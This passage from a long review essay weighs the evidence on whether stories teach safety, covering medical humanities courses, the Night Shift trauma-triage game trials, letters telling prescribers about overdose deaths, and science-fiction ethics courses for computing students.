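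Some gains also faded. A trial funded by Cancer Research UK found better communication in real consultations. Twelve months after the training, clinicians had kept some of the new habits but expressed less empathy than at the first assessment. In another study, patient satisfaction was higher on the trained wards after three months, but the difference had disappeared by six months.

Little of this can be attributed to narrative teaching, because 18 of the 33 programmes were mainly communication workshops and only two were mainly narrative medicine or storytelling. The narrative medicine course improved performance in a staged clinical examination, and the storytelling course improved participants' ratings of their own compassion. Both results are at Kirkpatrick's second level. The wider evidence isn't strong either. Serna-Menor and colleagues judged only three of the 19 trials that randomly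 assigned individuals to be at low risk of bias, and all 12 non-randomised studies to be at serious risk.

Hou and colleagues, who want narrative medicine in the core curriculum, also write that studies of its long-term effects on quality of care and patient safety are still lacking.

### Eight years later

A few studies have followed students for longer. Bernhardsson, Mathieu and colleagues (2025), in *The Enduring Effects of Medical Humanities on Medical Students*, surveyed doctors who had taken a five-week elective at Lund University in Sweden. In the course, they read novels, poems and accounts of illness, watched films, and discussed them almost daily. The 71 who replied had taken it about eight years earlier on average, and 83 percent said it had helped them in their everyday work. Some said it had given them words and images for dealing with their own despair and their patients'.

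Those 71 are a quarter of the 286 who took the course. If none of the others had benefited, the share would be about 21 percent instead of 83. The true figure is probably in between, but it would describe only the one student in ten who chose the elective. There was also no comparison group, and the only measure was the doctors' own opinion. Only 35 percent said the course had helped in exceptional situations, which may matter most for safety, although many found it hard to separate these from ordinary work.

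One study in Hoang's review also covered several years. First-year medical students in Taiwan who chose to take a course on psychiatry and Western literature had higher marks in psychiatry in their fourth year than those who didn't. The teachers attributed the higher marks to a fresher and more creative way of thinking. A simpler explanation is that the students who chose the course already liked psychiatry.

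A randomised trial can follow participants for that long. Coronado-Vázquez and colleagues cite one at Harvard Medical School, which found that doctors from a new programme were better at coping with psychosocial problems ten years later. They describe the programme as a humanities curriculum, but it also replaced many lectures with small-group work on medical problems, so the result can't be attributed to the humanities alone.

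### No evidence and evidence of no effect

Ousager and Johannessen stress that the shortage of long-term studies does not imply that the teaching has no effect. This is clearly right for patient outcomes, which hardly anyone has studied. A review that finds no studies of whether narrative medicine reduces medical errors provides no evidence either way.

In other cases researchers looked for a change and found none. Hoang and colleagues list three such studies in Taiwan. One tested whether visual art raised scores on the Jefferson empathy scale, one analysed the words students chose in reflective writing, and one assessed a course on attitudes to life and death. They also mention a palliative care course that did not improve ethical decision-making as its teachers had hoped. These results are evidence against the courses, but only for the outcomes measured, and small studies can miss modest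 benefits. Other studies that found no benefit may not have been published.

Studies on patients are lacking, but related findings allow a guess. In Serna-Menor's review, as in Ngo's trials, patients noticed less improvement than trained observers did, so an effect that is already modest on a questionnaire will probably be even smaller in patients. A large effect on patients' safety from a few reading sessions would be surprising, but a small one is possible.

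### Should the teaching have to prove its effects?

Ousager and Johannessen warned that without better evidence the humanities could lose their place in medical schools. Catherine Belling, who teaches medical humanities, replied in the same journal with *Sharper Instruments* (2010). She wrote that their article made her uncomfortable and even defensive, and objected that it seemed to treat such evidence as the humanities' only possible protection. Defenders of the humanities have since relied on three main replies.

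The most common response is that few parts of medical training could pass the same test. Houston, McFarland and colleagues (2018), in *Medical Humanities*, make this point but also want researchers to do the "heavy lifting" of finding out whether the teaching changes doctors' behaviour. Reviews of other subjects allow a rough check of the claim. *Use of Digital Technology for Developing Communication Skills* (2026) covers teaching with tools such as virtual patients. *Effects of Palliative Care Education on Healthcare Professional Students* (2026) covers care for the dying. *Interprofessional Educational Interventions to Improve Pharmacological Knowledge and Prescribing Competency* (2025) covers courses in which other professions help to teach future doctors to prescribe.

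| Subject taught | What the reviewers counted | Measured behaviour at work (Level 3) | Measured results for patients or organisations (Level 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities in Taiwan | 17 studies | 0 | 0 |
| Communication, with digital tools | 121 studies | 6 | 1 |
| Palliative care | 12 reviews | 5 | 0 |
| Prescribing | 42 studies | 2 | 8 |

The reply is fair for communication teaching, where about 6 percent of the studies reached the third or fourth level. If humanities studies did so equally often, a set of 17 would contain none that did about 36 percent of the time, so the result from Taiwan is unremarkable. Such gaps also have a practical reason. *The Forgotten Student* (2026), a review of generative AI in medical education, points out that researchers who study undergraduates rarely have access to clinical settings or patient outcomes.

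Prescribing is different, because at least 19 percent of its 42 studies reached the upper levels. At that rate, a set of 17 would contain no such studies only about 3 percent of the time. All 42 reported some positive result, which suggests that failures went unpublished, so the eight reported benefits to patients may be overstated. Still, the researchers did measure patient outcomes, probably because a wrong dose is easier to count than a lack of compassion. Prescribing is also the subject in the table most directly concerned with safety, so the reply that other courses are unproven too is weakest where a safety programme would need it. That reply also doesn't help someone choose between a course of stories and practice in analysing hazards.

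A second reply is that some benefits are hard to measure. Ousager and Johannessen themselves describe the obstacles to measurement as almost insurmountable, because so many other things influence how a doctor turns out. Perry and colleagues answer that even if art itself can't be measured, its effects on attitudes and behaviour might be. They suggest testing students with actors who play patients, interviewing the actors afterwards, and giving a comparison group a lecture on communication. The second reply is most convincing for benefits like those the Swedish doctors described. If a poem helps a doctor sit with a dying patient, that may be very valuable even if it never appears in a hospital's records.

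Part of this reply also applies to safety, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose that 1 percent of engineers contribute to a serious failure in a given year and that a course halves the figure. A trial would need about 4,700 engineers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, which is unreasonable to demand of a new course. But the Yale experiment with photographs suggests that a much smaller trial could measure how well engineers notice hazards. A course that claims to improve this skill should be able to show that its students find more of the faults planted in a design.

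The remaining reply is that the humanities are worth teaching for their own sake. One of the Swedish students made this case well, asking "Am I supposed to read literature to remain humane?" and calling a fixed list of learning outcomes for the humanities almost a paradox. This is a good reason to offer an elective, and it doesn't depend on evidence about patient outcomes. But most courses are meant to do more than teach the humanities for their own sake. Hoang and colleagues classed nine of their 17 studies as instrumental, meaning that teachers used the humanities to produce skills such as empathy or communication, and only six as treating the humanities as valuable in themselves.

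Coronado-Vázquez and colleagues favour a position between these two. They regard the humanities as part of the knowledge that good practice requires, since a doctor has to interpret a patient's circumstances as well as a blood test. On this view, teachers should assess how well a student understands the patient's situation. An engineering course could similarly ask students to explain why the operators of a failed machine acted as they did, then compare their answers with the investigators' findings.

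The argument that the humanities are worth teaching for their own sake does not apply to safety. A company could reasonably run a reading group because its engineers enjoy novels, but the group would not justify shortening its safety reviews.

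## Trials in which a story teaches a specific safety lesson

Most of the courses in those reviews had broad aims, such as empathy, and few researchers checked what doctors did afterwards. In a smaller group of trials, researchers use a story to teach one decision and then count how often people get it right. The most thorough of these trials test *Night Shift*, a video game for emergency doctors that Deepika Mohan, a trauma surgeon at the University of Pittsburgh, created with a games company in 2016. The latest trial tracked the real patients of 800 doctors for a year.

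### Injuries that look minor

About half of severely injured Americans first reach a hospital that is not a trauma centre, as Mohan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2018) explain in *Serious games may improve physician heuristics in trauma triage*. An emergency doctor there has to decide quickly whether to transfer the patient to one. Guidelines from the American College of Surgeons recommend transfer for severe injuries, but between 55 and 80 percent of these patients are not transferred, an error doctors call undertriage. The opposite error, transferring people with only minor injuries, is overtriage.

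In the latest trial, 94 percent of the doctors had taken the College's course on trauma, so ignorance of the guidelines is not an obvious explanation. Mohan's group blames pattern recognition. A doctor under pressure judges how closely the patient resembles a typical severe case, a mental shortcut that Tversky and Kahneman called representativeness. The shortcut works for a man with a gunshot wound to the abdomen but fails for an 80-year-old woman who has broken several ribs in a fall. In the University of Pittsburgh School of Medicine's *Video Game Improves Emergency Doctor Trauma Triage Decision Making*, Mohan explains that an older person with four broken ribs is as likely to die as a young person shot in the liver.

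Experience does little to correct the mistake, because emergency doctors do not routinely find out what happened to their patients. A doctor who admits the woman with broken ribs to an ordinary ward may never hear that she got worse, and will treat the next such patient the same way.

### How the plot is meant to correct the pattern

Mohan, Rosengart and colleagues (2016) describe the design of a videogame in *Testing a videogame intervention to recalibrate physician heuristics in trauma triage*. The player becomes Andy Jordan, a young emergency doctor who moves home after the disappearance of an estranged grandfather, Robert, and takes a night-shift job at the local hospital. The player has to find out whether Robert was murdered or chose to vanish, while treating the patients who come in.

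The original version of the game has twelve patients. Five are adapted from clinical practice and have severe injuries that look minor. Two have obviously severe injuries, and five have puzzling illnesses from the published case records of Massachusetts General Hospital. The designers added the illnesses and the obvious injuries because test players found the game tedious without them. The mixture probably also helps the teaching, because players cannot assume that every patient has a hidden severe injury.

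The player takes each patient's history, examines the patient, orders tests or calls a consultant, and then decides whether to admit, transfer or discharge the patient. If the player fails to transfer someone with a deceptive injury, that patient returns with complications that the player must treat, and relatives, colleagues or a supervisor criticize the mistake. Their criticism is personal, but it also covers the guidelines and the clues that the player missed or took too seriously. A player who made the right choice learns that the patient has improved, and is complimented and told the guideline.

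Mohan's group expected the game to work in two ways. First, by comparing cases that went wrong, doctors would learn which clues matter and that a frail person who has fallen over can be severely injured. This is the analogy mechanism, and the game points out what the cases have in common. Second, the emotion would make the lesson easier to remember. The missing grandfather is there mainly to make players care about Andy, so that a reprimand for Andy feels like one for them.

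The game also gives doctors feedback that they don't get at work. The consequences of a bad decision in a real hospital may appear days later in another building, but in *Night Shift* they appear within the hour, and the doctor who made the decision has to deal with them.

### The first trial

*Efficacy of educational video game versus traditional educational apps* (Mohan, Farris and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial with 368 emergency doctors. For an hour, half played an educational video game and the others used two apps based on the College's course, one a summary of the textbook with videos and checklists, and the other a bank of 550 multiple-choice questions. Within four weeks, the doctors worked through an online simulation of a busy shift with ten patients, four of them severely injured.

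The doctors who had played the game undertriaged 53 percent of the severely injured patients, compared with 64 percent for those who had used the apps, a difference of 11 points (95% interval, 5 to 16). When the researchers retested some of the doctors on new cases six months later, the figures were 57 and 74 percent. The gap grew mainly because the app group did worse than before, perhaps because the new cases were harder. Only 122 of the 200 doctors selected for the retest completed it.

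The trial also tested how the game worked. People rely more on mental shortcuts when they are overloaded, so some doctors got a harder version of the simulation, with sicker patients and fewer rooms. If the game had corrected the shortcut, the extra load should have harmed the app group's performance more than the game group's. It made no clear difference to either group, so this part of the trial could not show whether the shortcut had changed.

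Doctors liked the apps better than the game, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Gamified Triage Training*. A hospital that chose based on satisfaction, the lowest of Kirkpatrick's levels, would have chosen the apps.

The apps covered a whole course on trauma care, including how to put in a chest tube, while the game focused on one kind of mistake, so the trial did not quite compare a story with the same lesson in plain form. A list of ten deceptive injuries with a paragraph on each would have been a tougher test of the game.

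### The same lesson without the mystery

Some doctors in the first trial complained that the story was distracting, so Mohan's group built a second game with hardly any story. In *Shift: The Next Generation*, players have 90 seconds to sort ten patients. Half of the patients illustrate one principle, such as the danger of a moderate injury in a frail person. Players get feedback on every decision, pick out the clues that two of the patients share, take a break with a tile-matching puzzle, and then sort ten new patients.

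Mohan and colleagues randomly assigned 320 doctors to *Night Shift*, the puzzle game, the text apps or no training. They asked the doctors who got training to spend two hours on it. The table shows each trained group's undertriage rate minus the untrained group's, in percentage points, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Training | All severe injuries | Injuries that look minor | Obvious injuries |
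|---|---|---|---|
| *Night Shift* | −18 (−30 to −6) | −28 (−43 to −14) | −8 (−20 to +4) |
| Puzzle game | −17 (−28 to −6) | −18 (−32 to −4) | −16 (−28 to −4) |
| Text apps | +8 (−3 to +19) | Similar to no training | Similar to no training |

Overall, the mystery added no measurable benefit. *Night Shift* seemed to work better for the deceptive injuries it was meant to teach, but the intervals overlap widely and the simulation had only two patients with such injuries. Doctors' questionnaire answers about how absorbed they had been in the material were unrelated to how well they did. If transportation caused the benefit, the most absorbed players should have improved most.

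The trial suggests that the useful part of *Night Shift* is the series of cases with feedback. The plot about a missing relative seems optional, though it may be worth having if it leads people to finish the training. This doesn't mean stories are useless, because each patient in the puzzle game is also a short story, with a person, an injury and a decision that turns out well or badly.

### Recognising danger or sounding the alarm more often

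The early trials did not report overtriage, which was a serious gap because a doctor who transferred every patient would have had a perfect score. *An Educational Video Game in Trauma Triage at Nontrauma Centers* (Mohan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2025) filled this gap with a secondary analysis of the newest trial, which assigned 400 doctors to a revised *Night Shift* and 400 to their usual education. Both groups were due to take a new 36-case simulation soon after the first two hours of play.

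Undertriage was 22 percent in the game group and 38 percent in the comparison group, but the game group's overtriage was higher, at 39 percent against 34. To find out why, Mohan's group used signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for missing fewer dangers. A smoke alarm can miss fewer fires because it has a better sensor, or because someone has turned up the sensitivity, in which case burnt toast will also set it off more often.

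Doctors in the game group were slightly better at telling severe injuries from minor ones, with an effect size of 0.2. The game had a larger effect, 0.6, on how sure doctors had to be before arranging a transfer, making them transfer patients more readily. The designers had intended to improve recognition of severe injuries, and they acknowledge that the game mostly changed doctors' willingness to transfer patients instead.

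The change may be welcome for this decision, because the College of Surgeons wants undertriage below 5 percent, even if that means overtriage of up to 50 percent. The right balance could be different for other decisions. A programmer who has read several accident reports might object to more releases without getting any better at identifying the dangerous ones, and colleagues would soon stop listening. A trial of safety stories should therefore count false alarms as well as missed hazards.

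The two groups also differed in who took the test. In the game group, 87 percent used the simulation, compared with 58 percent of the others. This was probably because the game group kept a tablet worth about $300, while the others were promised a $100 gift card. Doctors who take a test for the smaller reward may be unusually conscientious, which would make the comparison group look better than it was. The result held after the researchers checked for the effects of missing data, but a gap this large leaves some doubt.

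### Real patients

Mohan's group first looked for an effect on real patients by tracing doctors from the two early trials in the records of Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for people over 65. *Outcomes after a Digital Behavior Change Intervention to Improve Trauma Triage* (2021) reports that undertriage fell significantly, from 58 to 41 percent, among doctors who had played one of the games, and fell from 56 to 49 percent among the rest, which was not significant. As with the film course for medical students, this pattern is weak evidence without a direct comparison of the two changes. That comparison gave a difference of 10 points, which could easily have been chance (p = 0.18). Only 228 of the 688 doctors had treated a severely injured Medicare patient at a suitable hospital, so the study was too small to determine whether the games had an effect.

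The 800-doctor trial was large enough to test this again. In *Using a theory-based, customized video game as an educational tool*, Mohan, Angus and colleagues (2024) describe it as a cluster trial because they randomly assigned doctors rather than individual patients, then followed all the patients each doctor treated. They asked the game group to play for two hours at the start and for 20 minutes every three months afterwards. To encourage players to return, they had added a set of short puzzles called *Graveyard Shift*, much like those in the earlier puzzle game. The comparison group received only the usual courses.

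Mohan, Chang and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Using Serious Games to Increase the Implementation of Trauma Triage Guidelines*. Over a year, the doctors treated 41,073 injured Medicare patients, 1,738 of them severely injured, at 1,147 hospitals. Doctors in the game group failed to transfer 402 of 819 severely injured patients (49 percent), compared with 527 of 919 (57 percent) in the comparison group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 7 percentage points, with an interval of 0.8 to 13 (p = 0.02).

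| Test | Doctors randomised | Comparison | Undertriage, *Night Shift* | Undertriage, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, simulation | 368 | Text apps | 53% | 64% |
| First trial, simulation six months later | 200 of these selected | Text apps | 57% | 74% |
| Latest trial, simulation | 800 | Usual education | 22% | 38% |
| Latest trial, real patients over a year | 800 | Usual education | 49% | 57% |

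This result is at Kirkpatrick's third level, behaviour at work, which hardly any of the narrative medicine studies reached. The interval includes very small benefits, but the doctors were making decisions about real patients, not answering test questions. They also had little chance to practise, since a doctor in the game group saw about two severely injured Medicare patients in the year. A 7-point improvement therefore means roughly one extra transfer a year for every seven doctors.

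The benefit in practice was less than half the 16-point difference in the same trial's simulation. Some loss was likely, since the simulation came soon after the game and the real decisions were spread over a year. Real transfers also depend on more than one doctor's judgment. Syfrah (2026), a website that reproduces the trial's registry entry, includes the investigators' warning that they attributed each decision to an individual although triage depends on its context.

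The trial found no difference in deaths and readmissions within 30 days. The estimate was 0.4 points in the game's favour, with an interval from 5 points better to 4 points worse. A trial of this size would probably find no difference even if the extra transfers did some good. Mohan and colleagues cite estimates that appropriate triage reduces deaths by 10 to 25 percent. If 20 percent of severely injured patients die or return to hospital within a month, and a transfer lowers that risk to 15 percent, seven extra transfers per hundred patients would prevent about one death or readmission in every 300 patients. A trial with 1,738 patients could not detect an effect that small. The game led doctors to transfer more patients, but whether it saved lives is still unknown.

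### What changed in practice, and for how long

Overtriage did not rise among the real patients, which Mohan finds reassuring, according to the University of Pittsburgh School of Medicine. If the game had only made doctors more willing to transfer patients, they should have transferred more who didn't need it. On this reading, the game did improve recognition, and the simulation was misleading.

There is some reason to doubt that the large change in willingness to transfer patients carried over to real wards. In *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making*, Mohan, Switzer and colleagues (2026) compared doctors' results on the simulation with their hospital records. Skill at recognising severe injuries in the simulation correlated moderately with the records (0.46) among doctors who saw at least ten such patients a year, but not among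 those who saw fewer. Willingness to transfer showed no significant correlation. The study had records for only 38 doctors.

The overtriage figure doesn't rule out that the doctors in the game group had simply become more willing to transfer any patient, though. The trial defined overtriage as the proportion of transferred patients who had only minor injuries. The game group transferred 51 percent of its severely injured patients, almost a fifth more than the comparison group's 43 percent. If it had also transferred almost a fifth more patients with minor injuries, overtriage would have been the same in both groups.

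Doctors followed the guidelines best in the 30 days after playing, then less closely until they played again. Mohan now wants to test shorter, more frequent sessions, perhaps 90 seconds a week. The fading effect doesn't fit the original idea very well, because a doctor whose picture of a severe injury had permanently changed should not need monthly reminders. It is closer to the result for the students who watched *The Doctor*, who had lost most of their gain in empathy scores a month later.

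The comparison group in this trial had no extra training, so some of the benefit could come from spending two hours on trauma. The early trials make this less likely, because doctors who spent the same time on text did no better than doctors who did nothing. But the revised game contains both the story and the puzzles, and this trial can't separate their effects. That doesn't matter to a hospital deciding whether to buy the game, but the 2018 comparison is better evidence on whether stories teach safety, and it found that the puzzles did as well without the plot.

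### Letters about a patient's death

The other trial with real-world results used a true event. A clinician who prescribes opioid painkillers may never learn that a patient has died of an overdose, because the patient just stops coming. Jason Doctor of the University of Southern California and colleagues worked with the San Diego County medical examiner to identify people who had died of overdoses involving prescription drugs. They randomly selected some of the clinicians who had prescribed to these people in the year before they died, and the medical examiner sent those clinicians a letter about the death. According to the USC Schaeffer Center's *Informing Clinicians of a Patient’s Fatal Overdose Changes Their Prescribing Behavior* (2018), the letter was supportive in tone and included official advice on safe prescribing.

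The trial covered 826 clinicians and 167 deaths. In the three months after the letters went out, the recipients' patients collected 9.7 percent less opioid medication, measured in morphine equivalents, than the comparison group's. Doctor, Stewart and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Prescriber Notifications of Patient’s Fatal Overdose on Opioid Prescribing*, found that the difference was still 7.1 percent in months 4 to 12, with an interval of 0.4 to 13.8. Recipients also started fewer new patients on opioids than the comparison group in those months, but they no longer wrote fewer high-dose prescriptions.

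Opioid prescribing fell sharply everywhere, so the comparison group was essential. The recipients' weekly average fell from 328 units before the letter to 132 in months 4 to 12, while the average among clinicians who got no letter fell from 329 to 142. Without the second group, the researchers might have credited a single letter with a 60 percent reduction, nearly all of which would have happened anyway.

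In other respects the design is stronger than almost anything else in this field. The researchers had permission to include clinicians without their consent, so they didn't have to rely on volunteers, and they took the outcome from the state's prescription database rather than a questionnaire. But the trial does not show whether the clinicians made better decisions. Less opioid medication is usually safer, but some patients need it, and the researchers did not measure pain or later overdoses.

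The letters involved much more than storytelling. Each reported the real death of the clinician's own patient, came from an official who investigates deaths, and included prescribing advice. Psychiatric News' *Opioid Prescribing Found to Drop After Physicians Notified of Patient Death* (2018) quotes the researchers' suggestion that clinicians may take more care "when they perceive they are being watched". Doctor and colleagues list two other possible explanations, the sender's authority and the ease with which a known death comes to mind. Only the last resembles the effect of a story. To separate these effects, a researcher could send some clinicians the same letter about a stranger's patient, and others only the prescribing advice.

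A later trial isolated the effect of adding a concrete plan to the letter. In *A randomized trial looking at planning prompts to reduce opioid prescribing*, Doctor, Kelley and colleagues (2024) studied 541 clinicians in Los Angeles County who had each lost a patient to an overdose. Some received the standard letter, while others received a version that told them to keep the recommendations at hand when their next patient came in with pain. The plan reduced opioid prescribing by a further 12.9 percent, with an interval of 6.8 to 18.5.

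That is at least as large as the effect of the original letter compared with no letter. It also suggests that a plan tied to a particular moment could help with the problem in Gick and Holyoak's experiments, where people often failed to think of a useful story without a hint, because the plan provides the hint in advance. A teacher who uses the Therac-25 case could end by having students write down when they should think of it, such as whenever someone proposes replacing a physical safety device with software.

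Mohan's group contrasts games with nudges, which steer people's choices by changing how the options appear. HealthDay's *Video Game Training May Improve Guideline-Concordant Trauma Triage* (2026) quotes their view that nudges try to manipulate clinicians and "fail to improve decisions in the absence of the intervention". The letters are a partial counterexample. Doctor describes them as a nudge, yet one letter had a measurable effect for up to a year, while the game's effect faded within months. Clinicians probably need fewer reminders after the death of their own patient than after the death of a simulated one.

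### Short stories compared with plain text

Four smaller experiments used brief written material and come closer to isolating the effect of the story. In *Evidence-Based Narratives to Improve Recall of Opioid Prescribing Guidelines* (2014), Kilaru, Perrone and colleagues randomly assigned emergency doctors at a conference to read either a summary of opioid guidelines or a fictional narrative with the same content and length. An hour later, the 82 doctors who completed the experiment wrote down everything they could remember. The narrative readers recalled an average of 3.1 of the guidelines' six themes, compared with 2.0 for the summary readers. False or irrelevant material appeared in 21 percent of the narrative readers' answers and 54 percent of the summary readers' answers.

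Both groups got the same facts in the same number of words, a comparison that most studies of story-based teaching lack. The narrative's advantage was also fairly large. This fits with Marsh's finding that people readily pick up facts from fiction, and here the writers had made sure the facts were right. But the doctors recalled one of the six themes better from the summary, so a story can also obscure a point. An hour is also a short time, and doctors who remember a guideline may not follow it. Nearly all the doctors in Mohan's latest trial had taken a course on the subject, yet they failed to transfer about half of their severely injured patients.

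Joung, Hesketh and Neal (2006), in *Using "War Stories" to Train for Adaptive Performance*, tested whether a story's ending affects what people learn from it. They trained 59 firefighters to command an incident. One group studied cases in which the commander made mistakes with severe consequences, while the other studied the same incidents with the mistakes removed. The results gave some support to the idea that people learn more from others' errors than from their successes. The evidence is modest, with about thirty people in each group, but the design is good because only the errors and their consequences differed. *Night Shift* uses the same principle when its patients come back in a worse state.

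Pilots have long read accident reports in flying magazines to learn from other people's mistakes. O'Hare, Mullen and Arnold (2010), in *Enhancing Aeronautical Decision Making Through Case-Based Reflection*, tested how readers should use such cases. Pilots who reflected on them made better decisions than a comparison group when they later met bad weather in a simulated flight, so just making accident reports available is probably not enough.

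In the last experiment, Ricketts, Shanteau and colleagues (2010) gave ordinary consumers safety instructions, some with short accounts of injuries added, and observed how they behaved. *Using Stories to Battle Unintentional Injuries* reports that people who read the accounts behaved about a fifth more safely than people who read instructions without a story. The experiment measured behavior rather than stated intentions, so it is better evidence than most questionnaires. However, participants did the task soon after reading, and following an instruction a few minutes later is much easier than noticing a hazard that no instruction mentions.

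### What the successful designs share

| Design | Known hazard | How people learn the consequences | Measured decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Night Shift* | Severe injuries that look minor | The patient returns in a worse state, and colleagues comment | Transfers of real patients |
| Overdose letters | Too much opioid medication | The medical examiner reports a death | Drugs dispensed to real patients |
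| Firefighters' stories | Errors in managing a fire | The case describes what the error cost | Performance after training |
| Pilots' cases | Flying into bad weather | The pilot reflects on a past case | Choices in a simulated flight |
| Injury stories | Unsafe use of a product | The instructions describe an injury | Behaviour during a task |

In every trial, someone already knew the right decision. Surgeons had written the triage guidelines years before Mohan built a game around them, and she chose the five deceptive injuries using studies of which patients doctors tend to keep instead of transferring. The story only had to help people recall an established lesson when they needed it. These trials therefore support using stories to teach hazards that investigators already understand, such as alarms that staff learn to ignore. They provide no evidence that stories help people foresee a new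 kind of accident.

Both designs with real-world results gave people feedback that their jobs did not normally provide. Many programmers also lack such feedback, because they move on to the next project and seldom meet anyone their software has harmed. A company could imitate the San Diego letters by telling the engineers who approved a release about a specific injury it later caused. The letter would have to be as supportive as the medical examiner's, or engineers might learn to avoid signing approvals. The short experiments with guidelines and product instructions gave no feedback on the reader's own choices, so feedback is not essential, but those experiments also tested people within minutes or an hour.

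Mohan's group measured a decision by counting transfers, so they learned that doctors benefited from a game they liked less than the alternative, that the benefit halved in real hospitals, and that it faded between sessions. An empathy scale would not have shown these effects. Measuring decisions does not make the teaching work, and the pattern in the table partly reflects which studies exist. Nobody has tested a broad course in narrative medicine in a comparable trial, and unsuccessful trials of narrow lessons may have gone unpublished.

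The obvious next experiment would give three groups the same cases and feedback, presented as a story with a full plot, as bare case notes or as a list of rules with examples. Mohan's puzzle game and Kilaru's matched texts each cover part of that comparison. In Mohan's study, where both games provided practice, the plot did not improve doctors' decisions. In Kilaru's, a narrative did help when the alternative was a page of recommendations. Stories may therefore work well in place of a dull summary but not in place of practice.

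## Ethics courses for computing students built on science fiction

The trials described above covered hazards that experts had already identified. But computing students may spend their careers on technologies that nobody has built yet, and their teachers want them to notice problems that no guideline covers. Science fiction appeals to these teachers because it shows imaginary technologies in everyday use. Courses built on it have become popular, but most of the evidence about them is what students and teachers said afterwards.

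### One textbook at six universities

Burton and colleagues teach with *Computing and Technology Ethics* (2023), a textbook three of them helped write. One chapter introduces ethical frameworks, and four others cover subjects such as privacy and professional duty. The book also contains twelve stories by writers including Ken Liu and Paolo Bacigalupi.

Students practise describing the same story using different ethical frameworks. Deontology judges acts by duties and rules, and utilitarianism judges them by their effects. Virtue ethics asks what a person of good character would do, and communitarianism starts from people's obligations to their community. In Liu's "Here-and-Now", about a boy who earns bounties for information, a deontologist might ask whether Aaron has a duty to keep his father's secrets. A utilitarian would weigh the app's many small benefits against the occasional serious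 harm. A virtue ethicist might worry about how the bounties affect Aaron's character, and a communitarian might worry about a neighbourhood where anyone can earn money by watching anyone else.

Burton and colleagues argue that each description raises different questions, so students who can switch between them should notice more hazards. This is plausible, but the frameworks are theories about right and wrong and don't explain how software fails. A student could apply all four to the app without asking what happens when somebody sends it a false answer.

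Most of the teaching takes place in small groups. At Simmons University, each team keeps one framework for the whole semester. Students from different teams then form new groups to discuss a text, each representing their own team's framework. At Carleton University, groups take the roles of people affected by a story's events and argue from their positions. Students at the University of Michigan-Flint must restate a classmate's view to that person's satisfaction before they criticise it.

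| University | Course | Use of stories | Reported response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Chicago | Required for computing students, up to 30 per section | One story with each framework, then student-led discussions | About 75% reported more empathy or compassion |
| Kentucky | Elective, recently expanded from 45 to 115 students | Close reading, alone and in groups | Most enjoyed the discussions; many skipped the rest of the textbook |
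| Tulane | Elective for 150 students, few from science or engineering | One story in a two-week unit | 4.6 out of 5 for materials and worksheets |
| Michigan-Flint | Required for computing students, 35 per class | A story read together online each week | No ratings given |
| Carleton | Elective for more than 60 computing students | Story, written exercise and role-play | 4.73 out of 5 in teaching evaluations |
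| Simmons | First-year writing course for 15 to 20 students | Teams apply one framework to every text | Nearly all valued the student-led discussions |

### Empathy and complaints

The 75 percent figure comes from students' final reflections and course evaluations at the University of Illinois Chicago. Many of these students gave the stories much of the credit. One wrote that taking the main character's position had made it easier to do the same with real people. Many others credited the discussions, where classmates explained a character's motives in ways they had not considered. This fits the suspicion from the laboratory research that a story has more effect when people talk about it.

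The percentage is high, but its meaning depends on whether anyone asked the students about empathy, which Burton and colleagues do not say. The course was meant to develop compassion, and students wrote their final reflections for the teacher who set that aim, so their self-reports may be biased. The teacher also hoped that students would keep noticing ethical hazards after the course, which would be closer to safety judgment, but the report includes no measure of this.

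A few students at Illinois Chicago complained that the course was "too much like an English class". Some found the textbook and the stories too hard to read, and many students there are not native speakers of English. Their teacher now assigns 8 to 12 pages for each meeting and explains other ideas in class. At the University of Kentucky, the library paid for students' access to the electronic textbook, but many read only the stories. One student there could not see how the readings related to computing.

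At Simmons, students wanted a system that would tell them what was right, and some disliked stories that seemed to invent moral grey areas. The Michigan-Flint teacher was concerned that graphic scenes in several stories could distress students who had survived abuse or confinement. The class skipped some scenes, and the teacher recommends warnings before each story.

Evaluations like these can show whether a course is workable, including whether students do and understand the reading and which activities they value. Complaints are probably more informative than praise because they identify specific things to fix. But without a comparison group, the evaluations cannot show that a course changed its students.

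The ratings also lack a comparison, since nobody knows what score the same teachers would have received for a course on the Therac-25 and other real cases. At Tulane, the textbook took up only two weeks of a course that also covered programming and the history of computing. Learners can also give higher ratings to less effective teaching, as emergency doctors did when they preferred the text apps to *Night Shift*.

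A proper comparison would be fairly easy at Illinois Chicago, where all computing students must take the course. The department could randomly assign half of its sections to discuss real cases instead of stories, then ask everyone to find the problems in a design document. It would need about 175 students in each group, or six full sections, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. It would actually need somewhat more, because students in the same section influence one another.

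### Inventing an episode

Some teachers have students write stories as well as read them. *Run Wild a Little With Your Imagination* (Klassen and Fiesler, 2022) describes the Black Mirror Writers Room, an exercise in which students invent an episode of *Black Mirror*, a television series that typically takes a current technology a step further and shows the damage. Small groups choose an issue, such as algorithmic bias or online harassment. They discuss where the technology might go, what harm it could do and whose story would best convey the warning. They then write a short description of the episode on a slide that looks like a Netflix page. When the groups present their episodes, the class also works out a "Light Mirror", a way to prevent the future they have imagined.

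One group, which had read about AI in hiring, imagined an automated interviewer that keeps an autistic applicant who does not make eye contact out of every job. Another group invented a medical app that replaces human diagnosis and then fails to recognise a pandemic. An engineer could use both ideas, for instance by testing the interview system with people who avoid eye contact or checking how a diagnostic model responds to an unfamiliar disease. An engineer would find it harder to know what to test after hearing about a home assistant that makes ever stricter rules until the homeowner is a prisoner.

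The hiring episode also shows that such stories depend heavily on what students already know. The students took the hazard from the assigned reading and added a person who suffers from it. This helped because statistics about error rates don't show which applicants to invite for a test. But a group that had read nothing about hiring systems might have written about robots instead.

Klassen and Fiesler interviewed 12 university instructors, two of whom had developed similar exercises. The instructors said that students enjoyed the work and used it to bring together ideas from the course. For one machine learning instructor who had been reluctant to lecture about ethics, the exercise offered another way to raise the subject. However, Klassen and Fiesler recruited people who had publicly said they used the exercise or who answered a call on social media, so the sample probably included few teachers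 who had tried it once and given up. The interviews also did not test what students learned, and Klassen and Fiesler think it would be a stretch to expect lasting effects from a single session.

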